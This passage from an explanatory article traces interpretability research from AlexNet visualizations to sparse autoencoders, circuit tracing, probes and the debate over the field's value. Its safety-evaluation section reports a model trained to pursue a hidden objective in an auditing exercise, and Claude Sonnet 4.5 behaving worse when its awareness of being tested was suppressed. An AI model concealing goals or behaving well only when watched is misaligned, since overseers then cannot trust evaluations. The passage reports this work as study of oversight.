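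Such comparisons became easier in April 2020, when OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of the units in eight vision networks, including AlexNet. Anyone could look through the units in all of AlexNet's convolutional layers, not just the first. Each unit had its own page with synthesized images and the dataset images that excite it most, so other researchers could check a claim about a unit by following a link. According to *Branch Specialization*, an early version of Microscope made it possible to discover that phenomenon.

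### From pixels to text

Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021. That December, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and colleagues there published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which applies the approach to small language models. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token.

The paper describes a close equivalent of the printed kernel for models that take tokens rather than pixels as input. In a model with no layers between input and output, multiplying the input weights by the output weights gives a table with a row for each token and a column for each possible next token. A large entry means that the row's token makes the column's token more likely to follow. Like a first-layer kernel, the table is readable because we know what its rows and columns represent. It is also enormous, with 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000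 tokens.

Activation maximization did not carry over as well to text. It uses the gradient to change an input in small steps, and words can't be changed gradually in the same way as pixel values. Researchers mostly look at the passages that activate a unit most strongly, using the same approach as the top-nine display.

The units of language models also tend to have several meanings, so Anthropic researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. In 2023, they broke down a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. A year later, they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held it at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

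Later research also returned to projection. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that traces how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku contribute to one another and to the next word. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method found a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

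The model's attention patterns determine which earlier words each position uses. To keep the calculation linear, the method fixes these patterns at the values recorded for that text, just as the deconvnet fixes its switches. Neither method explains the values it records. The Anthropic researchers list this as a limitation, and they say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts they tried.

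### Use in safety evaluations

Developers now use some of these tools to check models for dangerous behavior. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only converse with it failed. This shows that access helps, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so it doesn't show that interpretability was essential.

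According to its September 2025 safety report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested, so researchers used interpretability to check whether it behaved well only for that reason. They found directions in its activations associated with this awareness and suppressed them. Misaligned behavior then increased in some tests, which is evidence that conversations alone could not have provided.

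### The dispute over the program's value

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that a decade of mechanistic interpretability research had produced little of practical use. Their examples of disappointing methods include feature visualization, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. They doubt that anyone can compress a model with terabytes of weights into an explanation a person could understand. They recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns of activity across many units that correspond to concepts such as honesty and then controlling those patterns.

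Some of the strongest evidence for their view came from within the field. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it was making sparse autoencoders a lower priority. When the team tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds that didn't appear in the training examples, a linear probe (a single weighted sum of a layer's activations) did better than classifiers built from a few autoencoder features. In December, Nanda, who by then led the team, and his colleagues went further, announcing that they would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and choose problems on which they could measure progress. According to a January 2026 paper on probes for detecting misuse of Google's Gemini models, the work it describes informed probes now running in products.

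A probe computes ⟨φ(x), v⟩, as Szegedy and colleagues did for random directions in AlexNet, but its v is learned. It can detect a harmful request without explaining how the network recognizes one. The DeepMind result is therefore a strong argument against using autoencoders as detectors, but it doesn't show that networks are impossible to understand.

Defenders of the program disagree about how much to expect from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that the company aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Nanda argued a month later that interpretability would probably never be reliable enough to rule out deception, but was still worth having alongside other safeguards.

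Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in reply to the DeepMind team's change of direction. In November 2025, he and his colleagues had trained small language models with nearly all their weights set to zero. For several simple tasks, the circuits they isolated were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality. The circuit that closes a quotation with the matching mark had 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, another records whether the mark was single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end. This explanation is as complete as those of the best-understood circuits in InceptionV1. But these models need at least a hundred times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and no one has yet built a large one.
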